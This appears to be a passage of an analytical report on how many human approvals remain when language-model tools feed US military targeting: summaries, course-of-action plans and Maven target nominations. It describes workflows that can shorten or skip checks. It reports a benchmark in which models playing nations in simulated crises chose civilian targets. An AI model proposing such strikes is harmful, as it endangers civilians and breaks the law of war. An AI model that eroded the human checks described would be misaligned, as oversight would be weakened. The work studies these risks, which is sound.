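The collateral damage estimate predicts the harm a particular weapon would do to civilians and civilian property around a particular target. Analysts follow a five-step method standard across the Defense Department. The U.S. Air Force cautions them that an estimate for one weapon and set of conditions may not hold for another, because small variations can change the result a great deal. The analysts give the commander an estimate but don't approve or refuse the strike, so they don't add to A.

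Their estimate can still change A, because the rules of engagement may reserve targets with high expected harm for a more senior commander. The most sensitive targets go through the combatant commander, who is responsible for a whole region or function, to national authorities. If the estimate is too low, a target can stay on the ordinary approval path and miss the senior approval without anyone deciding to skip it.

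The table reflects the lawyers' advisory role under Air Force doctrine. Judge advocates must be constantly available to the planners, and they review targets against the law of war and the rules of engagement, but commanders and operators make the final decisions. The legal adviser in the earlier hypothetical unit had a blocking approval on the routine path because that unit's rules gave the adviser one. A real unit could adopt the same rule, which would make its A one higher than the baseline.

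After validation, a team at the air operations center collects the nominations from the army, navy, air and other components, ranks them, and settles conflicts at a coordination meeting. The result is a draft of the joint integrated prioritized target list. The list usually has more targets than the available aircraft can attack, so the staff draw a "cut line" where they expect to run out of aircraft. The joint force commander approves the list in whole or in part.

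The baseline assumes that the commander looked at each entry, which is generous for a long list. A commander with mild doubts about one entry also has a reason to leave it on the list. The U.S. Air Force reminds commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target may invalidate a whole group of targets meant to produce an effect together, and staff must then find another group.

Next, planners turn the approved list into a master air attack plan, which groups aircraft into packages and sets their times over the targets. They usually present the plan to the air component commander for a decision. That decision adds a fifth blocking approval to those of the vetting analysts, the validation team, the joint force commander and the aircrew.

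The number of approvals, A, falls from five to four if the joint force commander delegates approval of the list to the air component commander. The Air Force recommends this because the targeting expertise is in the air operations center and a separate coordination board might become unnecessary, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow it. The air component commander then approves both the list and the attack plan, which counts as one approval under the rule for double signatures. A would return to five if the joint force commander had already approved the target for a standing list of targets in the region. In Afghanistan, the components had no such list when they nominated targets.

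### From the order to the release

The air tasking order carries the decision to the squadrons and can specify the weapon, aim point, time on target and fuse settings. The team that writes it passes on decisions that others have made. Components can still submit critical changes to their target requests after the commander has approved the list. A changed target counts as a new item under the counting rules, so the earlier approvals cover it only if staff send it through them again. Late changes may therefore be a shorter path through deliberate targeting.

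At the squadron, planners and intelligence specialists should check that the target information is valid and accurate. The U.S. Air Force lists what they should check, including coordinates, elevations, dive angles, fuse instructions and collateral damage considerations. But it ties this detailed check to cases where direct electronic transfer of the data is impossible or fails. When the transfer works, people have less reason to look at the numbers. Better software can therefore remove a human check that a chart of approvals would not include.

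These unit checks do not add to A, because skipping them does not stop the mission under the doctrine. If a squadron requires a signature on the coordinates before takeoff, that signature is a blocking approval.

The mission commander, who may be flying one of the aircraft, makes the last decision before execution. The baseline counts the mission commander and the crew that releases the weapon as one approval because they can be the same person. By this time the crew normally holds engagement authority, the power to order or permit an attack on a particular target. The air component commander passes this authority to the operators once the planned missions are approved, and they may strike without calling back for permission as long as they follow the order's instructions and the rules of engagement. The F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's account worked under this kind of arrangement.

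A crew can refuse to release, and if it does nothing, no bomb falls. Its approval therefore blocks.

### Targets found too late for the order

The staff who run dynamic targeting belong to the combat operations division, the part of the air operations center that supervises the current day's missions. They follow six steps, known together as the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

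In the find step, a sensor or an analyst detects something that might be a target. In the fix step, staff point more sensors at it to positively identify it and determine its location. In the track step, staff keep it in view, and if the sensors lose it, they may have to repeat the fix step or even the find step.

Most of the human checking happens in the target step. Staff choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage, check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, and obtain the required approval to engage. They have to complete the validation and list approval that a deliberate target would have gone through over several days. The U.S. Air Force notes that the target step can be the longest. In the engage step, the headquarters confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator. Assessment happens after the strike, so the people doing it cannot stop the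 strike.

The whole sequence may have to finish in minutes. To save time, the Air Force suggests doing steps simultaneously where possible, and doing much of the thinking beforehand by setting clear priorities and procedures. These are standing approvals, so they don't add to A.

Speed also has drawbacks that the count doesn't show. The Air Force says faster strikes leave less time to analyze threats and less attention for details such as fuse settings and the direction of attack. An aircraft diverted from another mission carries weapons chosen for a different target. Commanders may accept more risk when a target is dangerous enough to attack as soon as it is detected. The risks they are supposed to weigh include harm to civilians and friendly troops.

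Some targets of opportunity already have a folder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish unscheduled targets from unanticipated ones, and an unscheduled target may have passed through vetting weeks earlier. Those approvals still count for the claims in the folder, but not for a new claim, such as a report that an enemy commander has just entered the building.

### Who can approve an urgent strike

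For dynamic targets, the U.S. Air Force wants engagement authority to go to the command post that has the best picture of the situation and can talk directly to the operators. The joint force commander can delegate authority over time-sensitive targets to the air component commander, who can pass it to the director of the air operations center or the chief of combat operations. A crew whose target wasn't in the order may need clearance from a control aircraft or a forward air controller, who directs strikes from the ground or the air. The operations center can also pass authority to the crew itself, with conditions it must meet before releasing a weapon. Authority over some sensitive targets stays above the joint force commander.

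Delegation does not reduce A if a junior officer simply replaces a senior one. It reduces A when the new holder of the authority already has another role on the path. Three cases show how:

- An analyst finds a vehicle, a staff officer validates it as a target, the chief of combat operations approves the attack, and the crew releases the weapon. A is three. If the chief also does the validation, A is two.
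- A forward air controller on the ground finds the vehicle and clears an aircraft to attack it. The controller is now the author of the item, so only the pilot counts, and A is one.
- A pilot who holds engagement authority finds the vehicle and attacks it. Nobody else has to agree, and A is zero.

There is a reasonable case for moving authority down the chain of command. A controller who can see the street may judge an attack better than a general who sees a symbol on a screen, and Boulanin and colleagues wanted people at the point of use to judge the specific attack. But the force then loses a second person who might notice that the first is wrong, and the count of decision points measures that loss.

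Commanders may not always be able to choose. The Air Force expects enemies to disrupt its communications and wants its people trained to carry out missions when cut off from higher-level decision makers. If a unit's rules let crews engage new targets under these conditions, the count has to include that path.

### When one aircraft both finds and strikes

An armed drone can detect a vehicle with the same camera that would guide its missile. According to the U.S. Air Force, the find and fix steps may then happen almost at the same time, without another sensor. The target and engage steps may also finish without "a lengthy coordination and approval process".

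This wording allows for a short approval. If the crew has to radio an officer who can say no, A is one. If the crew already holds engagement authority, A is one when a crew member who didn't identify the vehicle has to agree to the release, and zero otherwise. Almost no handoffs remain either, because the sensor and the weapon are on the same aircraft.

In the crewed case, a person has looked at the vehicle, judged it to be a target and decided to fire. A is zero because that person's judgment is the item being counted, and nobody else checks it. A is also zero when a language model sends commands straight to a drone, but then no person has judged the command at all. Comparing the two zeros without saying whether a person or a model produced the item would make the two cases look equally automated.

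### Piloted aircraft and cruise missiles

A pilot with a targeting camera and clear weather may notice a playground where the target folder describes a barracks. A crew launching a cruise missile is usually too far away to see the target, as when a Tomahawk hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. When the crew can't see the target, it can't catch a mistake about what the target is, so its approval doesn't count for that kind of mistake. This lowers A for a deliberate strike from five to four, or from four to three if the air component commander approves both the list and the plan.

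The launch crew may still count as a decision point for a mistake in copying the coordinates, if it can compare them with the order. A piloted aircraft loses its advantage in bad weather, as the F-16 does in Ekelhof's example.

Some people study the target site before a missile is launched. One US air-launched cruise missile, the JASSM, uses a model of the target area to guide itself at the end of its flight, and a single Air Force intelligence wing produces all of these models. A specialist there might well notice that a building looks wrong. But the Air Force describes making the models as a production task and does not say that the specialist can stop the mission, so this step adds nothing to A.

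The same organization, under an earlier name, developed about 75 percent of the targets for the 2011 air campaign in Libya and more than 90 percent of the Tomahawk targets, according to Major General Margaret Woodward, who commanded US air forces in Africa. So for most of the Tomahawks, the people who knew the target best were at a supporting center, and no crew flew to the site to check their work against it.

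### Accounts from Central Command and NATO

A headquarters at war may arrange targeting differently from how doctrine describes it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives a description of the military's targeting process from Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. It serves as background to the work of US Central Command, which ran the strikes on Iran. In his account, a commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists. A weaponeer matches the targets with available munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would lead to. The strategy and plans staff then turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff write air tasking orders from that plan.

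Most of Joshi's account matches the doctrine, including the lawyer's advisory role. It doesn't mention vetting by outside analysts or the commander signing a list, but this is weak evidence that either step is missing, because Joshi was describing who does the work and had no reason to list every approval. The account includes six steps and at least five groups of people, but only the commander clearly has the power to refuse, so a count of decision points can't rest on an organization chart.

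Defense One adds that Pentagon policy, whose main text on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, still requires humans to select all targets. This would guarantee at least one human decision, but not a check by a second person. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds. This would shorten T but would not necessarily change A.

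NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has a wider political scope, covering the process from political and military strategic guidance and oversight downward, according to a summary. The effect on the count depends on when politicians act. Guidance that NATO governments agree on in advance is a standing approval and leaves A unchanged, but a rule requiring a government to approve a particular target would add a blocking approval, much as the US review of sensitive targets does.

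### The baseline figures

The number of software handoffs has the weakest support. The U.S. Air Force names many of the programs involved but does not trace a target through them. A deliberate strike plausibly needs at least four handoffs, from the folder into the shared target database, then into the tasking order, the squadron's mission-planning software and the aircraft. Using the programs for choosing weapons and estimating collateral damage would add more. An urgent strike might need two, one into the operations center's display and one by data link or radio to the aircraft.

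These transfers have caused problems even without a language model. Incompatible versions of the main target database forced targeteers in some theaters to find workarounds for moving data. Older maps can use a different coordinate reference system, so coordinates that are correct on one map may be wrong on another until someone converts them.

Every value of A below is an estimate, because doctrine sets out the steps but lets each headquarters decide how many people perform them. The range of 72 to 120 hours combines two figures from doctrine, the time to develop an order and the 24 hours it runs. The cruise missile row assumes that the target has been misidentified, and the other rows assume that the crew can see the target.

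| Type of strike | A | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, joint force commander approves the list | 5 (estimate) | about 4 (estimate) | 72–120 hours (doctrine) |
| Deliberate, air component commander approves both list and plan | 4 (estimate) | about 4 (estimate) | 72–120 hours (doctrine), or about 36 for a late entry (estimate) |
| Deliberate, by cruise missile | 3 or 4 (estimate) | about 4 (estimate) | 72–120 hours (doctrine), plus flight time |
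| Dynamic, through the operations center | 2 or 3 (estimate) | about 2 (estimate) | sometimes minutes (doctrine) |
| Dynamic, forward air controller finds the target and clears the aircraft | 1 (estimate) | about 1 (estimate) | minutes (estimate) |
| Dynamic, one crew finds and strikes | 0 or 1 (estimate) | 0 (estimate) | minutes or less (estimate) |

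## Counting for summaries and for course-of-action plans

The baseline starts when a person first describes an object as a possible target. A language model's summary or draft plan often comes before that and usually contains nothing that a weapon could load. It leads to a strike only if someone believes the summary or picks the plan. Counting therefore means tracing that belief or choice through the approvals that doctrine describes, and the count tends to be high.

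### Summaries and the people who read them

It matters much whether the first reader of a summary also has the source. Users of Maven Threads do, because the tool works on documents they have uploaded. Maven Agent Studio, another tool in MSS, gives users "interactive assistants equipped with enterprise-specific information and tools", according to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. Such an assistant could presumably answer from records the user has never opened. US Central Command's installation of MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024, far more than one analyst could follow.

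MSS also has a feature that helps staff share intelligence with allies. It combines a policy library that runs on a language model with automatic distribution of releasable products to partner networks. If one of those products contains a model's summary, the ally's targeting staff may get the summary without the source.

Palantir sells a separate platform, MetaConstellation, for combining satellite, radar and text data. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, say its language software searches text for hostile actors, their locations and intent, and analyzes intercepted communications. They also complain that journalists often seem to echo Palantir's marketing, so this description is better read as what the product is marketed to do.

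Everyday use is much wider. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general-purpose models, has reached 1.5 million users, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). Most of their summaries presumably never contribute to a strike, and nobody could trace every summary forward to find the ones that do. It is more practical to start from a target folder and trace each statement in it backward to see whether a model wrote it.

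### One omitted sentence

Suppose an analyst uploads 60 pages of reports about a border town and asks a model for a one-page summary. An early report places a militia's radio post in the old customs house. A later one mentions that the customs house has been a clinic since March. The model keeps the radio post and leaves out the clinic. This invented error then passes through a deliberate strike:

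1. The analyst reads the summary and writes an assessment that lists the radio post. The 60 pages are a click away.
2. A targeteer reads the assessment, opens a target folder and enters "militia radio post" as the building's function.
3. Vetting analysts check the folder. It cites the assessment, which looks like ordinary human work.
4. The validation team compares the building with the no-strike list. The clinic is missing from the list because nobody has passed on the report.
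5. The joint force commander approves a target list that includes the radio post.
6. The air component commander approves an attack plan with a mission against it.
7. The aircrew sees the right building at the right coordinates and releases the weapon.

A includes the five approvals in the baseline plus those of the analyst and the targeteer, who now receives the false claim instead of originating it. In all seven, the approver sees the claim and the conditions for a blocking approval are met, so A is seven. If one person does the analyst's and the targeteer's work, A is six.

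But only the analyst has the sentence about the clinic at hand. The other six can reject the claim but see no reason to. The vetting analysts are the most likely to catch the omission, since they may hold separate reports on the town or ask what the assessment was based on. If the assessment doesn't mention that a model condensed the reports, they have little reason to reopen 60 pages that a colleague has apparently read. The aircrew might notice patients queuing outside the clinic, but only in daylight.

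The omission also makes the collateral damage estimate too low, because the analysts will treat the occupants as militia members. The strike may then not be sent to a more senior commander for approval.

Omissions are harder to catch than inventions. If a model invents a radio post, the analyst can search the reports and find within a minute that it isn't there. To discover that the model left out a clinic, the analyst has to read the reports in full, which takes two hours at two minutes a page. The summary was supposed to save that work. A sensible record of this count would read "A = 7, one with the source".

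### When the clinic is across the street

A small change in the example lowers A from seven to one. Suppose the customs house really is a radio post, and the clinic opened in the building opposite. The model again leaves out the clinic. Everything in the target folder is now true, but the space for concerns about nearby civilians is empty.

The commanders see a radio post and the rating "expected civilian harm: low", but nothing about the building opposite, so their approvals don't count for this error. Neither do those of the targeteer, the vetting analysts or the validation team, unless one of them has other information. The crew doesn't count either, because it sees only a roof. That leaves the analyst, who had the 60 pages, so A is one. If the analyst had used an assistant that gave an answer without its sources, A would be zero, though the strike would still have seven signatures.

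When a summary omits something, later approvers have nothing to question, as with the software fault that drops a hospital from the list of protected sites. The number of human decision points to report for a summarizing tool therefore depends mainly on whether the summary's first reader can open the source.

A summary can also inform an urgent strike. An analyst in the air operations center might read in a summary that a launcher has moved into an orchard and report it to the staff who run dynamic targeting. The baseline for that path is two or three, and the analyst adds one, so A is three or four for a false claim that everyone on the path sees. If a forward air controller reads the summary and clears an aircraft to attack, A is two. If a crew with engagement authority reads it and acts alone, A is one.

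### How a model turns intent into candidate plans

A commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation should achieve. Staff officers turn it into courses of action by working out which forces could achieve it, by what route, in what order and at what risk. Software can do part of this by using the intent and data on the available forces to generate many possible plans, discarding those that would run out of fuel or time, and ranking the rest.

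The US Air Force has tested such software in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the third, DASH-3, the people and the software got the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating particular targets, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The tools then produced plans that accounted for risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team behind the series, gave the example of a bomber that can approach a target from several directions. Each direction carries its own risks and needs its own support, such as refueling aircraft or attacks on air defenses, and software can work these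 out for every direction.

Air Force officials mostly spoke of "machines" and "AI systems" and did not name the companies. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that Ohlund warned about the risks of "utilizing LLMs", which suggests that at least some of the tools used language models. The results are therefore evidence about planning software in general, and only partly about language models.

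### What the Air Force experiments measured

| Experiment | Task | Software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Battle management decisions | "Seven-fold" faster, with no more mistakes than people | – |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Matching weapons to identified targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Complete courses of action | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool | About 19 minutes, 48% workable |
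| MASH, May 2026 | Identifying objects, matching weapons and planning | 5 or 6 taskings (people with a tool) | 1 tasking in the same 50 to 60 minutes |

The DASH-2 times amount to a 400-fold difference in speed per plan. The plans' quality is less clear. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy on par with people's. Both statements can be true if the people's plans also had many faults, which the 48 percent in DASH-3 makes plausible.

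The test conditions may have lowered the 48 percent figure. The scenario included space, cyber and naval problems, but most of the participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The organizers also deliberately put them under time pressure. The 97 percent comes from the best of several tools, whose developers had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative documents so that the software could use them. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team.

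The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the software had stopped making the kind of mistake General Claude described. One participant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", and Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

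Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing an executable plan. The steps can't be counted as human approvals, because software may do the other twelve as well. The May 2026 experiment, called MASH, used software for more than generating courses of action. Tools from different companies identified objects, matched them with weapons and generated plans, and an Air Force program called an orchestrator passed data between them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

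Chaining tools can hide the first tool's output. Suppose the first tool labels an unknown vehicle as a launcher. The label then passes through two more programs, adding two software handoffs, before a battle manager (the officer who directs aircraft and weapons during an operation) sees a finished plan. If the screen displays "launcher" with some evidence, the battle manager counts as a check on the label. If it displays only an aircraft, a route and a time, the battle manager checks the plan but not the label.

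Another DASH in July 2026 used tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action, Henley reports in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The rules of engagement changed while the crews were working, which is a useful test because a plan written a minute earlier may no longer be lawful to carry out. Henley also reports that the Air Force intends to move tools that pass these trials onto classified networks, but gives no new figure for the share of workable plans.

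### Thunderforge and plans for a whole theater

DASH concerns decisions that take minutes. Thunderforge, a program of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is meant for staffs that plan campaigns across a region. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the unit awarded Scale AI a prototype contract in March 2025 that also included Anduril's Lattice software and a Microsoft language model, with Indo-Pacific Command and European Command as the first users. The system is supposed to draft operations plans and orders and test courses of action in automated wargames.

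Thunderforge is also meant to criticize plans. Several software agents examine a war plan from the viewpoints of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners may have missed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of this in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. The agents' criticism does not increase A, but it could give a planner a reason to refuse a plan that would otherwise have looked sound.

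The main published result is that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. *Media Monitor* (2026) attributes the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization", in an item about a Scale AI eBook. The same figure appears in the headline of a sponsored page, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The result deserves less weight than the DASH figures, which also have problems, because it is reported without the number of teams or an explanation of how the testers judged quality.

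Even so, 36 percent is a believable effect on a whole staff task, though far below 400-fold. Mission analysis includes reading, arguing and briefing, which software speeds up less than it speeds up generating options. The same applies to T. DASH-3 cut the writing of a plan by about 18 minutes, which is less than half a percent of a 72-hour air tasking cycle. On an urgent path that takes 30 minutes, the same saving would be 60 percent.

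Scale AI describes Thunderforge's workflows as "always under human oversight". Like "human in the loop", the phrase doesn't show whether a planner has to approve each draft.

### Counting from the draft plan

When a draft plan for a deliberate strike names a specific place to attack, A is again seven. A planner has to put the draft forward, the joint force commander has to choose it, and a targeteer has to build a folder for the place. The target then goes through vetting, validation, the air component commander and the aircrew. The joint force commander counts only once, despite acting twice, first to choose the plan and later to approve the target list.

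But a plan can do damage without naming a target. Suppose the model generates a plan that calls for destroying an enemy's fuel depots first and falsely states that the region's hospitals have their own fuel supply. The planner and the commander can question that claim. Once the commander chooses the plan, depots become a priority, and targeteers prepare a folder for each one. The folders are accurate but don't mention hospitals.

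Validation cannot catch this error because the objectives now come from the model's plan, so later approvers check each strike against the mistake itself. For the sentence about hospital fuel, A is two, however many people sign the individual strikes. If the model had relied on the assumption without writing it down, A would be zero. Requiring every draft to list its assumptions could therefore restore two checks with almost no extra work.

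An urgent strike on a target that staff have already identified has a shorter path. Ohlund said a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber effect but prepares the options for a general. A is three if the battle manager, the commander and the crew must each agree, and two if the commander has delegated the decision to the battle manager.

### Why choosing is a weaker check than writing

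Picking one of three drafts adds one to A, whoever wrote them. But who wrote the alternatives affects how much the choice can correct.

Suppose three planners each write a plan, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of making the earlier mistake about hospital fuel. All three plans will contain it only 2.7 percent of the time. Otherwise the commander has at least one sound plan, and any disagreement between the drafts draws attention to the question. If one model instead writes all three plans from the same briefing, with the same 30 percent chance of making the mistake in all of them and otherwise in none, the commander has no sound plan 30 percent of the time, about 11 times as often.

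Real cases fall between these extremes, because planners on one staff share briefings and habits, and a model will vary its drafts if asked. But the direction of the effect seems right. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call the wider problem "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who rely on the same models lose the variety of viewpoints that would let them recognize what those models miss.

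A long list of plans doesn't solve this, and a person may not have time to read it. Two companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The Department of War mentions one case in which 70 percent of the recommendations were valid and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, about 90 of 300 solutions would be invalid. A person who tried to read all 6,000 in that hour would have 0.6 seconds for each, so software has to rank them and make a shortlist. The commander then chooses freely, but only among the handful of plans on that list.

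Writing a plan also forces people to learn things. An officer who has to schedule an attack on a fuel depot will probably look up who else uses the fuel. An officer who compares finished plans can skip that step. In an experiment described in Small Wars Journal, 14 students did a mission analysis by the usual methods and two students did one with AI agents they had built. If a commander signs the result, A is the same in both cases, but the number of people who might have read an annex and remembered an awkward detail falls from 14 to two.

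This matters for a popular proposal to make headquarters smaller. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) proposes using AI to shrink the part of a staff that produces information, while leaving largely intact the part that coordinates it and answers for it. Richards and Arrington worry about losing redundancy, mainly because a small staff may not survive a cut network link or the loss of a section chief. But the people who produce information also open the sources, so this reform could keep every approval and leave few people who could tell an approver about the clinic.

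None of this shows that people write better plans. In DASH-3, more than half of the plans people wrote were unworkable, while someone who accepted the best tool's plans without reading them would have been wrong 3 percent of the time. If those rates held in a war, using the software would prevent many more bad plans than the weaker check would let through. But the evaluators judged matters such as fuel and the mix of forces, so a plan to bomb the clinic in the customs house could have passed.

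### What models propose when they choose the targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a benchmark study from the Oxford Internet Institute, comes closer to that concern. It had language models play nations in a simulated crisis, choosing actions turn by turn from a fixed catalogue. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulations set in three regions. It recorded how often the models chose civilian targets and how often they chose dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military. It also assigned strikes a simulated civilian casualty value to measure how much harm a model would tolerate.

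In the simulations, every model attacked civilian objects, which breaches the rule of distinction in the law of war. Breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, with a mean casualty value of 28.4. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, with a mean casualty value of 17.6. Across the models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

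No person reviewed the models' simulated strikes, so the results show what the models would propose to a reviewer, not what would happen after review. If a reviewer caught nine civilian strikes in ten, 0.35 per simulation would remain with Llama and 0.09 with Gemini. The choice of model doesn't affect the count of human decision points, but here Llama proposed almost four times as many unlawful strikes as Gemini.

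The rise over time matters when staff and a model revise a plan together. The tenth version is a new model output with its own count, so a commander who approved the first version has not approved it. If later versions tend to accept more civilian harm, the last approval is the one that matters, and by then people are likely to be tired and to assume the plan is settled.

These models are now old. Drinkall tested them off the shelf and does not claim to predict how a system adapted for military use would behave. Newer models can explain strategy well. In a test called MilBench at the U.S. Army War College, no faculty member failed any of the commercial models on the college's oral examination. But explaining strategy to an examiner is a different task from choosing targets over many turns, so that result doesn't show that the problem has gone away.

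### The counts for both roles

The figures below are estimates made by adding these steps to the doctrinal baseline. H includes a handoff from the model's tool to a staff document and another to the target folder, if the path has them.

| Output and path | A | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with a false claim, deliberate strike | 7 | about 6 | 72–120 hours, plus time in the files |
| Summary with a false claim, urgent strike through the operations center | 3 or 4 | about 3 | minutes |
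| Summary with an omission that later documents don't reveal | 1, or 0 if the reader lacks the source | about 6, or 3 if urgent | minutes to months |
| Plan that names a target, deliberate strike | 7 | about 6 | 72–120 hours, plus planning |
| Plan with a false assumption behind its priorities | 2, or 0 if unwritten | about 6 | 72–120 hours, plus planning |
| Plan against an identified target, urgent strike | 2 or 3 | about 2 | minutes |

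Feeding summaries straight into a tool that offers commanders targeting options would shorten their path more than any other change. A false claim would then pass two people, the commander and the crew, instead of seven, and T would fall from days to minutes. The change would also remove the analyst, who may be the only person with the source. The Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns its findings into options "within seconds", according to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). Richards and Arrington say it leaves target selection to people. The network's count of decision points depends on whether an analyst has to read the findings before they become options.

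For plans, the most drastic change would be to let the top-ranked option proceed unless someone objects. On the urgent path, this would turn the battle manager's and commander's approvals into veto windows and reduce A from three to one. The remaining approval would come from the aircraft's crew, and an uncrewed aircraft has no one on board to give it.

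## Counting for target nomination

A nomination names something to strike, so it enters the targeting process at a later stage than a summary or a plan, which someone must first read, believe and turn into a target. In MSS the steps after a nomination happen largely on one screen, which removes most of the software handoffs and makes the process much faster. It is harder to tell whether it also removes approvals.

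### From a detection to an order

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the path at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* reproduces the talk and stills of the screens. The steps below combine that demonstration with the CSIS explainer and Probasco's (2024) account, in *Building the Tech Coalition*, of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system.

1. A computer-vision model finds a vehicle in drone video and draws a box around it.
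2. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
3. A user right-clicks on the vehicle and chooses "Nominate to board". This creates a target record, which appears as a card on a shared board.
4. An algorithm ranks the weapons that could attack the target, and a user picks one.
5. Someone in the chain of command approves the strike.
6. A user sends the order, and the weapon's crew carries it out.

Stanley described the third step as "left click, right click, left click", according to Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider article. The target in the demonstration was a car in a parking lot. The software ranked a machine gun on a Stryker armored vehicle first and estimated that it would need 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

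In the demonstration, one user seems to do everything up to the order. If a unit worked that way, that user and the Stryker's gunner could each stop a language model's nomination, so A would be two. Probasco describes a fuller arrangement in which the software passes each request to the chain of command under the Army's usual doctrine. If a separate officer approves the request, A rises to three.

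The board is a poor guide to the number of approvals. Its seven columns are "deliberate", "dynamic", "pending pairing", "paired", "in execution", "pending BDA" (battle damage assessment) and "complete". Stanley said that each column involves a different kind of decision, but the last two come after the strike, and one person might move a card through several of the others.

### One system instead of eight or nine

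With the eight or nine systems that MSS replaced, the same work took hours, Stanley said. A detection that passes through nine systems in a row makes eight handoffs between them and a ninth to the weapon. In MSS only the last one is left. Suppose that a targeteer, an approving officer and a gunner each have to say yes, both before and after the change:

| | Nine systems | One system |
|---|---|---|
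| A | 3 | 3 |
| H | 9 | 1 |
| T | 2 hours | 5 minutes |

The two-hour figure is an assumption because Stanley gave no exact figure. The five-minute figure is the Stryker's 4 minutes and 23 seconds plus about half a minute of clicking. T falls by 96 percent and H by almost 90 percent. A stays at three, but the targeteer and the officer now have about half a minute between them.

Fewer handoffs can also mean fewer mistakes. Probasco says the manual process left room for errors at every stage, from collecting the data to granting permission. If people miscopy a grid reference once in 200 times, about 4.4 percent of references will be wrong after nine handoffs, compared with 0.5 percent after one, which leaves approvers fewer errors to catch.

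The table assumes that A stays at three. The best public evidence on whether it did comes from *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Katrina Manson, the journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven. The people building MSS worked with a decision loop that had humans at six points. Manson said that with MSS, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one a person's role was becoming supervisory. That seems to leave two points where people act as before.

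If all six people could originally refuse a target, and the supervisor can now step in only when something looks wrong, A fell from six to two. If the people at the four changed points only labeled images and moved data, A was two all along. Manson did this reporting in 2023 and 2024, mostly before Claude was added to MSS, so it offers little evidence about what language models have changed since.

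People still make the final decision to strike, Manson said, but Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not a human in the loop. The directive on autonomous weapons does not ban weapons that identify and fire on targets without human involvement, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). So the policy may not guarantee even the one human decision per target that Defense One described.

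### Confirming the detection or the nomination

An analyst who confirms a detection has not necessarily checked the language model's output. Suppose the analyst confirms a box labeled "truck", and a language-model agent then reads the confirmed detection and writes "probable rocket launcher, recommend strike". The confirmation adds nothing to A because it came before the recommendation. If the agent instead reads the raw detections first, and the same analyst, looking at the same video, then has to accept or reject its recommendation, A rises by one.

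The first arrangement at least gives the language model more accurate labels. The Brennan Center notes that in 2024 Maven's algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. An agent that reads unconfirmed detections may confidently repeat many wrong labels. The safest design has one person confirm the label before the agent reads it and another review the nomination afterwards, although only the review adds to A.

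Even a check in the right place can involve little scrutiny. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) about an Army artillery targeter who was skeptical of the system at first and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up. He could see little about why the software had flagged them. If nothing went forward until he clicked, his approval was blocking and adds one to A. It belongs at level 3 on Sharkey's scale, where a person approves a target that a program has selected.

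### What Claude does in MSS

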